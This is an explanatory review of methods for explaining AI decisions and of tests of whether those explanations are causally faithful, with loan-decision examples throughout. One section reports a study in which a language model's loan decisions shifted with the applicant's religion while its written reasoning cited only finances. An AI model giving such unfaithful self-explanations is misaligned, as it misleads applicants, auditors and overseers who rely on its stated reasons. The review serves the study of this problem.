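# Testing whether explanations of AI systems are causally faithful and whether they generalise

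## What explanation methods produce and what is claimed for them

Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain why an AI system behaved as it did. Its basic tool is the explanation method, which takes a trained model, and usually one input, and describes the model's behaviour in terms a person can understand. Engineers use these explanations to find faults, auditors use them to look for discrimination, and people disadvantaged by a decision use them to contest it. All of these uses assume that the explanation is true of the model, and most assume that it will also hold for new cases.

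In the 1970s, it was fairly easy to explain a program's output accurately. MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, ran on rules its programmers had written by hand, so it could explain a diagnosis accurately by printing the rules it had used. Neural networks have no such rules. Training adjusts up to billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody writes down what any of the numbers is for. Beisbart (2026) observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists have trouble saying why a system returned a particular output.

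### The main kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan application that lists income, existing debts and years in the current job, and includes a short note from the applicant. The model bases its refusal on a number. For example, in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a language model decides on mortgages by choosing between two permitted letters, one for approval and one for denial, and the gap between their scores measures how firmly it decides.

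A feature attribution divides responsibility for that number among the parts of the input. For example, debt might have pushed the output towards refusal by 0.30 and low income by 0.12, while years in the job pushed it the other way by 0.05. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP, which is based on game theory, measures how much adding debt to each combination of the other features changes the output, then averages those changes. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as each input value changes by a tiny amount.

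Concept-based explanations use ideas that people already have, even when no single word or number in the input expresses them. An example is "the letter's informal tone counted against the applicant." A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced the other outcome, such as an income 8,000 higher.

Other methods analyse the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, and it might recover the applicant's debt ratio from the twelfth layer. A circuit is a subset of the network's components said to carry out a behaviour. In this case, it might be a few components that compare debt with income and pass the result to the output. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features, many of which researchers can label in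 words, and it might show that a feature labelled "financial distress" was active. A language model can also give a self-explanation, such as "I declined this application because the debt-to-income ratio is too high."

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest count of what researchers have built. It reviews 312 papers that each introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Plain importance scores were the most common type of explanation, appearing in 27% of the papers. Single predictions were explained in 64% of the papers, and some property of the model as a whole in 30%. These papers predate the chatbots that made self-explanations common.

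### Twelve claimed properties

Nauta and colleagues also collected the qualities that researchers want in an explanation and grouped them into twelve properties. The first six in the table concern the explanation's content, the next three its presentation, and the last three its user.

| Property | What it asks of an explanation |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Is it true of the model? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it account for? |
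| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
| Contrastivity | Does it show why this outcome occurred instead of another? |
| Covariate complexity | Are its features ones that people understand? |
| Compactness | Is it short enough to take in? |
| Composition | Are its format and organisation clear? |
| Confidence | Does it include a measure of certainty? |
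| Context | Does it suit the user's needs and expertise? |
| Coherence | Does it agree with what people already know and believe? |
| Controllability | Can the user correct it or interact with it? |

The review uses "correctness" to mean faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Generality has no row of its own, but parts of it fall under continuity, which the reviewers link to whether an explanation carries over beyond a particular input, and under completeness, where one measure is the share of cases that an explanation covers. Many authors use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, but Nauta and colleagues reserve it for agreement between the outputs of the explanation and those of the model. They insist that such agreement does not establish correctness, because two procedures can make the same decision on every loan in different ways.

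No method is likely to do well on all twelve properties. A complete explanation tends to be long, and a correct one may conflict with common sense. Which properties can matter less depends on the use. A bank that wants its letters to be readable for customers may well put compactness first.

When someone relies on an explanation as evidence, it needs to be causally faithful, meaning that a change in the thing it names would change the decision in the way it implies. Without this property, even a well-organised explanation misinforms them. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, points out that a civil court asks whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's action. Similarly, a loan applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know whether the bank would have lent the money but for some fact about them,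 and only a causally faithful explanation can help answer that.

Generality matters because people often use explanations in place of tests that nobody ran. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify a problem. For example, nobody can list in advance every way a complex system might fail, or write down everything that "fair" means in lending. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in fifty explanations and then clears the model for the next fifty thousand applications is assuming that what the explanations describe also holds for the new applications.

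### Faithful and plausible are different things

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Most later work on testing depends on this distinction. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since it gives the judge no reason to look further.

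In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model refused one version and approved the other. Its written reasoning covered only finances both times, and either explanation would satisfy a loan officer. Yet the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the refusal and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

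One flipped pair proves little, since the model answered each version only once and might have answered differently on a second run. But chance flips should be equally common in both directions, and over 2,500 applications the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The sentence may have conveyed other information along with religion, and although the researchers used a second model to screen out confounded edits, they concede that some probably got through. That would make it harder to tell what changed the decision, but the model's explanation would still be wrong to attribute it entirely to finances.

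An explanation can also look absurd but be correct. Nauta and colleagues cite a well-known example in which a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, so an explanation that highlights the snow is correct.

### Interventions, counterfactuals and Pearl's three rungs

Causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about cause and effect from data, describes causal relationships precisely using structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables and, for each one, a function that computes its value from the variables that directly influence it and from background factors. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, write it as ⟨U, V, {f_V}, P⟩, where U contains the background variables, V the variables under study, f_V the function for each of these, and P the probabilities of the background values. Neural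 networks fit this definition. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) represents a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations, and Y is the output.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual function, and leaves every other function unchanged. Examples are deleting the sentence about religion from the input and setting a neuron inside the network to zero. A counterfactual concerns a single case that has already happened. To compute it, one infers the background factors from what happened, makes the change, and recalculates the outcome with those factors held fixed.

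Pearl arranges causal questions on three levels, which later authors call the rungs of a ladder.

| Rung | Form | The loan question |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y given x) | Among past applications, did those that mention religion fail more often? |
| Intervention | P(y given do(x)) | If we add the sentence to applications, how does the approval rate change? |
| Counterfactual | P(yₓ given x′, y′) | This applicant mentioned religion and was refused. Would leaving it out have brought approval? |

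Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Observational data alone, however plentiful, cannot show what an intervention would do. An ordinary experiment cannot show what would have happened to a given individual under different conditions because, as Pearl notes, nobody can rerun a drug trial on the same patients without the drug.

The second gap can be wide, as a toy model in Ibeling and Icard shows. In a version adapted to loans, a sentence about religion reverses the decision on every application, and a hidden coin flip determines whether it helps or hurts. Adding the sentence to thousands of applications leaves the approval rate at 50%, so the experiment shows no effect even though every decision depended on the sentence. The statistical test in Arcuschin and colleagues would also miss this, because it detects only an excess of flips in one direction. More generally,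 Ibeling and Icard prove that experimental evidence settles the counterfactual questions only in a topologically negligible set of causal models, and that no statistical evidence could verify an assumption strong enough to close the gap in general.

Neural networks are easier to experiment on than patients because the input and the intervention together determine the output, and a researcher can rerun the same input with one thing changed. Chatbots complicate this because they usually choose their words partly at random, so a true counterfactual has to reuse the same random draws, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) explains. A more basic problem is that rerunning the model with a neuron set to zero shows what the model would have done without a concept, such as religion, only if the neuron corresponds exactly to that concept, which is a separate claim.

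Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to research on language models' internals, using the example of a chatbot that declines harmful requests. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether the chatbot will decline, researchers have learned that the layer contains this information, but not that it computes the decision. If they edit the activations and the chatbot starts declining, they have shown that the edit works on the prompts they tried, but not that they found *the* mechanism or that the edit will withstand new ways of bypassing the model's restrictions. Sparse autoencoders and their labels belong on the first rung, and circuits that researchers check by disabling components on the second.

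In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The count depends partly on treating verbs like "encodes" as causal claims, which some researchers may not have intended. Still, readers who want to act on a finding will often take the stronger reading.

### Checking an explanation without an answer key

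For almost any model worth explaining, nobody knows the true cause of its behaviour, so an explanation can't be tested by comparing it with that cause. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to score against. If an explanation seems strange, inspecting it can't show whether the model is reasoning strangely or the explanation method is broken.

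Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations into three levels. *Application-grounded* evaluation gives explanations to experts doing the real task, such as lawyers working on cases of discrimination in lending, and measures whether they do it better. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people and computes a stand-in for the explanation's quality, such as its length. It is cheap, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once human studies have validated the class of model. They want each level to inform the others, so that researchers choose stand-ins that track what happens in real use.

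Even the most realistic level doesn't measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers. Of these, 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies used domain experts, so about 5% of all the papers included an application-grounded evaluation. About 58% reported a quantitative evaluation, and this group overlaps with the papers that included user studies. A third offered only anecdotes, meaning a few examples that looked right. Seventy-three papers measured exactly one of the twelve properties, most often coherence, which is another name for plausibility.

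## What causal faithfulness means

Defining a faithful explanation as one that accurately describes a model's reasoning leaves open what a neural network's reasoning is and when two instances of reasoning count as the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers answer these questions with assumptions they seldom state. Some assume that two models reason the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. Others assume that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs if and only if it makes similar decisions on them, or that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. None of these assumptions is likely to hold fully. An explanation simplifies the model, so it is bound to be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs, instead of declaring it faithful or not.

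A few months later, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called the requirement "vague and incomplete". They considered systems in which a selector picks some words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. By the usual standard, the selected words are a perfectly faithful explanation, since the predictor had no other input. But the selector reads the whole text and could signal a decision through its choice of words, for example by picking words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. To see whether this was possible, they trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For one system that sorted news stories into four topics, this classifier predicted the decision 41.4% of the time, against 25% by chance. As they concede, this doesn't prove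 that the predictor used the positions, but the definition of faithfulness doesn't rule that out.

They concluded that a faithful explanation must accurately describe the causes of the decision, and that people must understand it as describing those causes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, agree that the requirement is incomplete. Anyone testing an explanation must first decide what it implies about the model, and different choices can lead them to rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

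### The causal concept effect

A causal definition replaces "reasoning" with something a researcher can measure. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the causal concept effect as the average change in a model's output when someone changes one concept in the input and leaves the others alone:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

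Here f is the model, X the input, C the concept, and c and c′ its old and new values. E is an average over the inputs that some process produces, such as people applying for loans. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, added the individual causal concept effect, for a single input x that arose in circumstances u:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

The formula still includes an average because the same person in the same circumstances could have worded the text in several ways. With one counterfactual text per case, the ICaCE is the model's output on that text minus its output on the original.

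Suppose three loan applicants wrote formal notes, and a researcher rewrites each note informally without changing any facts. The model gives these probabilities of approval:

| Applicant | Formal note | Informal note | ICaCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| Ben | 0.55 | 0.31 | −0.24 |
| Carla | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The CaCE is the mean of the last column, −0.10. So "an informal tone counts against applicants" is true of the model on average but false for Carla. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures these effects as CEBaB does, therefore compares explanations of a whole model with the CaCE and explanations of single cases with the ICaCE. An average can also hide large effects. In the toy model adapted from Ibeling and Icard, the sentence about religion has a CaCE of zero, though it reversed every decision.

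Goyal and colleagues showed why correlation is a poor substitute for measuring causal effects. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. The network learned to ignore colour. Switching a bar's colour didn't change the network's prediction, so the CaCE of colour was zero. TCAV, a concept-based method that relies on correlations, nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0, compared with zero on a dataset with balanced colours.

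The CaCE depends on where the inputs come from as well as on the model. If the bank in the example begins lending to students, the effect of an informal tone may change even if the model stays the same. The definition also assumes that someone can change one concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues admit that this assumption may fail when concepts exclude one another.

### Ranking causes in the right order

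Many explanation methods score changes on their own scales, so their scores can't be compared directly with changes in probability. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) proposed a weaker requirement called order-faithfulness, which says that a method should score one change above another if and only if the first has the larger CaCE. Suppose a higher income adds 0.20 to the probability of approval and a formal tone adds 0.10. A method that scores them 9 and 2 passes because it ranks income higher, while one that scores them 0.14 and 0.15 fails, even though its numbers are closer to the true effects.

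According to Gat and colleagues, a faithful explanation must correctly rank factors by how much they affect the model's output, though a correct ranking is not enough to make an explanation faithful. Someone checking a hiring model for bias needs to know whether gender affects its decisions more than experience does, and a method that gets this order wrong has failed at the task.

They also proved that methods working only from observed data can't guarantee the right order. The proof takes any process that generates data and adds a hidden common cause. The observed data look the same, but for some model the true order of two effects reverses. The method gives the same scores in both situations, so it must be wrong in one of them. Methods that compare each input with a counterfactual version always get the order right if the counterfactuals are correct on average. This condition matters in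 practice because a language model asked to make a note informal might also make the applicant sound less reliable.

### Four distinctions

A causal claim can still be ambiguous in several ways. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has high debt or has been in their job for less than a year, and an applicant has both problems. High debt is sufficient for the refusal but not necessary, because the short employment would have led to a refusal anyway. Reducing the debt alone therefore has an ICaCE of zero, and so does lengthening the employment alone. Neither would be a cause under a but-for test, although together they fully account for the refusal.

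Researchers often measure the two properties separately, with formulas that Shanklin and colleagues set out. If s is the model's score for the decision it made, then:

sufficiency = s(whole input) − s(named parts only)

comprehensiveness = s(whole input) − s(everything except the named parts)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, counterintuitively, low sufficiency. If the model scores refusal at 0.95 whenever either problem is present, an explanation that includes only debt gets 0 on both measures, which is excellent for sufficiency but poor for comprehensiveness.

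A feature can also cause a model's output without causing the outcome the model predicts. In an example from Abraham and colleagues, readers give four stars to a restaurant review that praises the lobster, and two stars to a version that calls it terrible. If a model's predicted rating drops only from 4 to 3.5, its explanation should report the half-star effect on the model, not the two-star effect on readers. Confusing these two kinds of effect can be dangerous in medicine. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues warn in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that treating a symptom may improve a model's prediction without changing the patient's underlying condition.

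Explaining a model's behaviour is also different from explaining its internal mechanism. The CaCE and ICaCE depend only on the model's outputs for given inputs, so an explanation can get every effect right without identifying the components that produce it. Identifying those components requires intervening inside the network.

Finally, an effect may be direct or total. Imagine a hiring model that ignores gender but rewards years of experience, in an applicant pool where women have fewer years because of career breaks. If a researcher changes an applicant's gender and holds experience fixed, the score stays the same, so the direct effect is zero. If experience changes along with gender, as it would have in that person's life, the change in score is the total effect. Gat and colleagues hold intermediate variables like experience fixed only when they want the direct effect. Toker and colleagues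 let each change affect everything it influences, so they measure total effects. Both measurements could be accurate, though a company defending the model would presumably cite the direct effect and a rejected applicant the total effect.

### Suppressor variables

A small example has caused much of the argument over what a correct explanation is. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a model that must work out y, which is either 1 or −1, from two features:

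x₁ = y + n

x₂ = n

Here n is noise unrelated to y. The perfect model is x₁ − x₂, because the noise cancels. If y is 1 and n is 3, then x₁ is 4, x₂ is 3, and the output is 1. On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting y, but as *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out, it becomes informative once x₁ is known. If x₁ is 4, an x₂ of 3 means that y is 1, and an x₂ of 5 means that y is −1.

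A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses the patient's age to correct for this.

Most popular methods, including gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations, assign some importance to x₂. Wilming and colleagues derived this for a slightly more general version of the example. One exception is Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. Here the output is y, which is unrelated to n, so x₂ scores zero.

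Haufe and colleagues think crediting x₂ is a mistake. They propose a minimum condition called the statistical association property. A method satisfies it if every feature given non-zero importance is statistically associated with the target variable. They argue that without this property, a doctor can't use an attribution to check a diagnosis against medical knowledge, and a scientist can't use one to look for new risk factors.

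Haufe and colleagues blame the way researchers develop these methods. Researchers invent an algorithm, then treat whatever it highlights as important. The LIME paper, for example, never defined which features the method *should* highlight, so nobody can say when it is wrong. The model's weights can't settle the matter either, because if x₁ and x₂ were independent, the same weights would combine information from both instead of removing noise from one. Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to start from what a particular user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, then design a method and test it on data with known answers. They expect this to produce several definitions of correctness, since a regulator checking for discrimination and an engineer looking for unused features have different questions.

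The case for formal definitions seems right, but the example doesn't show that crediting x₂ is wrong as a claim about the model. Setting x₂ to 0 while leaving x₁ at 4 raises the output from 1 to 4, so the input x₂ has a direct effect. The noise n has no total effect, because it moves both features and its effects cancel out.

An auditor who mixes these up could make the model worse. Suppose n is the part of a patient's blood pressure due to age. The auditor sees that the model puts weight on age and has that input removed. The model is left with only x₁, which equals y + n, so its output now varies with age when it didn't before.

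### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) offer a way to settle such disputes. They argue that an attribution can describe either the model or the data, and that the right choice depends on how the attribution will be used. Their argument concerns Shapley values, which SHAP computes. SHAP measures the effect of adding each feature to combinations of the others, so it needs values for the features missing from each combination. Observational Shapley values take these from cases that resemble the one being explained in the features already known, which gives E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Interventional Shapley values take them from the whole population, which gives E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

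An example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows the difference between observational and interventional values. A model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but in the data the two are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For an input of (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. Observational values split this equally, 0.25 each, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Interventional values give all of it to x₁. Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version because the question is what the model does with its inputs, which doesn't depend on how features cause one another outside the computer.

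Chen and colleagues tested both interventional and observational Shapley values. Using data from the lending site LendingClub, they trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset the top-ranked ones to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. For a linear model like theirs, this is nearly true by definition, because interventional values measure how much such a reset changes the output. In a second test, they simulated patients' drug responses, which were determined by 40 of 1,000 genes. Observational values identified more of the 40. The model tended to rely on one gene from each correlated group, and observational values also assigned some of the credit to the other genes in the group.

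Each version has a drawback. Observational values can credit a feature that isn't an input to the model, such as body mass index in a mortality model that Chen and colleagues built without it. That misleads someone debugging the model, but it could help an auditor who suspects other features are acting as proxies for an excluded one. Interventional values require running the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, such as the teenage grandmothers mentioned in *Rational Shapley Values* (2021). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that some researchers in risk management prefer the observational version because it avoids such combinations.

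The interventional version is the relevant one for causal faithfulness, because it concerns what would happen if the inputs changed. The observational version wouldn't satisfy Haufe and colleagues either, because in the suppressor example it gives x₂ half the difference between y and the best guess at y from x₁ alone, which is generally not zero.

### An impossibility theorem

Even an interventional Shapley value may not tell people what they want to know, which is often how the output would respond if a feature changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. They proved that such inferences are unreliable in general, both for SHAP and for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient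 along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. The theorem has six premises:

1. The attribution is complete. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, Σφⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
2. The attribution is linear. If the model simply adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model.
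3. The baseline, which might be the training data or a blank image, includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
4. The model comes from a rich class, in which any behaviour near x can go with many different behaviours further away. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.
5. The user sees only the attribution for this input, and can't run the model on others.
6. The user's way of interpreting attributions has to work for every model in the class.

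Under these premises, for any two possible behaviours, such as "approval becomes more likely as income rises" and "approval becomes less likely as income rises", no rule that uses the attribution to distinguish them can guarantee a true positive rate above its false positive rate, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

The idea of the proof is simple when income is the only feature. Two models can both give an applicant 0.5, with one rising with income at that point and the other falling. We can then adjust each model at much higher and lower incomes until its average over the baseline is 0.3. By completeness, income gets a score of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in both models, so the user can't tell from the score which model rises with income. Linearity extends this to models with more features, since a model may ignore all of them except income.

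Perhaps the easiest way to avoid the theorem is to give up completeness. The plain gradient isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, as long as the change is small enough. There is no such guarantee for larger changes, such as a raise of 8,000. The theorem also wouldn't apply to a baseline made up only of very similar inputs, but then the scores would no longer compare the applicant with a typical one.

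Restricting the class of models to linear ones helps, because every method then recovers their behaviour exactly, but it excludes neural networks. A looser restriction may not be enough. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random. At the point they examined, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gave the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time.

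One might also stop requiring the rule to work for *every* model, since ordinary training may never produce the models on which it fails. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to judge which way to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

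The results on direction may be somewhat unfair to SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues took a higher score as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output, because published work interprets scores this way. In a linear model, though, the interventional Shapley value is βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), where βⱼ is the feature's weight and μⱼ its average. An applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score for income even when earning more would help. A user who knows the average can correct for this. The problem affects only the experiment, because the theorem covers every possible interpretation.

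The remaining option is to let the user run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a user who changes a feature enough times and observes the output can find out whether the model is sensitive to it. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten features changed together takes about 20,000 trials, and this grows exponentially with the number of features. The calculation also requires a limit on how fast the output can change, which few people know for a large network.

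## Testing faithfulness by removing parts of the input

The most common direct test of an explanation also works by running the model on altered inputs. If an attribution ranks debt as the main reason for refusing a loan, removing debt from the application should lower the refusal score more than removing anything else. So a researcher removes the highest-ranked part of the input, then the next, and so on, recording the model's output after each removal. Most models need an input of fixed size, so removing a part usually means replacing its value. For example, a researcher might turn a pixel grey, or set an income to zero or the average.

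### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose a lender's model scores applications for refusal using three warning flags, each 1 if raised and 0 if not. Flags a and b come from two credit bureaus that recorded the same missed payment, and c marks high debt. The score is

s = 0.6 max(a, b) + 0.4c

An applicant with all three flags scores 1.0, and removing a flag means setting it to 0. If an explanation ranks c first, then a, then b, removing the flags in that order takes the score from 1.0 to 0.6, 0.6 and 0. This is the deletion curve. The insertion curve starts with every flag removed and restores them in the same order, which takes the score from 0 to 0.4, 1.0 and 1.0. Researchers summarise each curve by the area under it, which for n parts is roughly

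deletion = (1/n) Σₖ s(input without the top k parts)

insertion = (1/n) Σₖ s(top k parts only)

A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. This one scores 0.40 on deletion and 0.80 on insertion. Ranking a first, then c, then b gives 0.53 and 0.87, which is worse on deletion but better on insertion.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for ten measures of this general kind. Some average the fall in the score instead of the score that remains, or stop once the prediction changes. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number.

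### Why two removal tests can disagree

The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores in the previous section come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Both measures apply to explanations that select some of the words in the input. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's score when the input contains only the selected words, and comprehensiveness is the fall when those words are removed.

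DeYoung and colleagues scored a full ranking of words by averaging over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They offered both scores as a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question.

For the applicant with three flags, the scores are:

| Explanation | Score with only these flags | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these flags | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
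|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {a, b} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| {a, c} | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

{a} scores better than {c} on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness, because a and b are redundant. Keeping only a preserves the full 0.6 for the missed payment, but removing only a changes nothing, because b still indicates the missed payment. If the model ignored b and computed 0.6a + 0.4c, {a} would score better on both measures. Allowing two flags doesn't resolve the conflict, since {a, c} is better on sufficiency and {a, b} on comprehensiveness.

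Both scores are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. An applicant deciding whether to get one bureau's record corrected needs comprehensiveness, because a score of 0 means the correction wouldn't change anything. An auditor checking whether a single report of a missed payment can push someone most of the way to refusal needs sufficiency. The choice will often matter for text, where redundancy is common. A hostile review, for example, usually has several hostile phrases.

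Infidelity tests the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, treat an attribution as a prediction of how far the score will fall, and measure the average squared error:

infidelity = E[(φᵀI − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a random change subtracted from the input x. When the change I removes flags, φᵀI is the sum of those flags' attributions. A lower score is better.

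For the applicant above, SHAP gives a, b and c attributions of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A rival explanation gives them 0, 0 and 0.4. If the test removes one flag at a time, the true falls are 0, 0 and 0.4, so the rival has a perfect infidelity of 0 and SHAP has 0.06. If the test averages over all seven combinations of flags, SHAP has 0.05 and the rival 0.10, because the rival's attributions miss the fall that occurs when a and b are removed together. Yeh and colleagues showed that many existing methods each minimise infidelity for some kind of change, so the researcher's choice of change partly determines which method scores best.

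Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite rankings of explanations. Their example uses a fairly ordinary model, in which raising an input never lowers the score.

Guo and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that an attribution does best on all ten of their measures if its sums track the model's responses as closely as possible for every set of removals. But when inputs are redundant, such an attribution may not exist. In the lending example, c would have to outrank b because removing c alone has more effect than removing b alone, but b would also have to outrank c because removing a and b has more effect than removing a and c.

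### The out-of-distribution objection

All these tests assume that the score falls because the model has lost information. But a photograph full of grey squares is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Setting an applicant's income to zero has the same problem, because the model processes the applicant as having no income rather than an unknown income. Setting the flags to 0 avoids this only because 0 is a normal value for them.

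Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier correctly labelled 76.68% of test photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the useful information, so the first classifier failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

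A better replacement value is only a partial fix. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared several replacement values for images and found that those that remove information efficiently also push images out of distribution faster. Insertion has a similar problem because it starts from an image made entirely of replacement values. Methods then score best by getting the model out of this unusual state in the fewest steps, which isn't the same as finding what the model used in the original image.

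### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They apply an explanation method to every training and test image, replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, train a new model from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. They repeat this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced. Because the new model was trained on images altered in the same way, a fall in accuracy should mean that the images have lost information.

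They checked this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative, using the worst possible ranking, which placed those four last. Accuracy fell quickly when features were removed without retraining the model, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it held steady until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

On real photographs, three popular methods did worse than a random ranking of pixels on all three datasets and at every level of removal. These were plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method. Without retraining, the same methods had seemed to work. Two others, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both compute an attribution for each of 15 noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these attributions and VarGrad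 takes their variance.

ROAR requires training many models. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each, for a total of 2,700 models. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, which took 120 training runs, too many to do on ImageNet.

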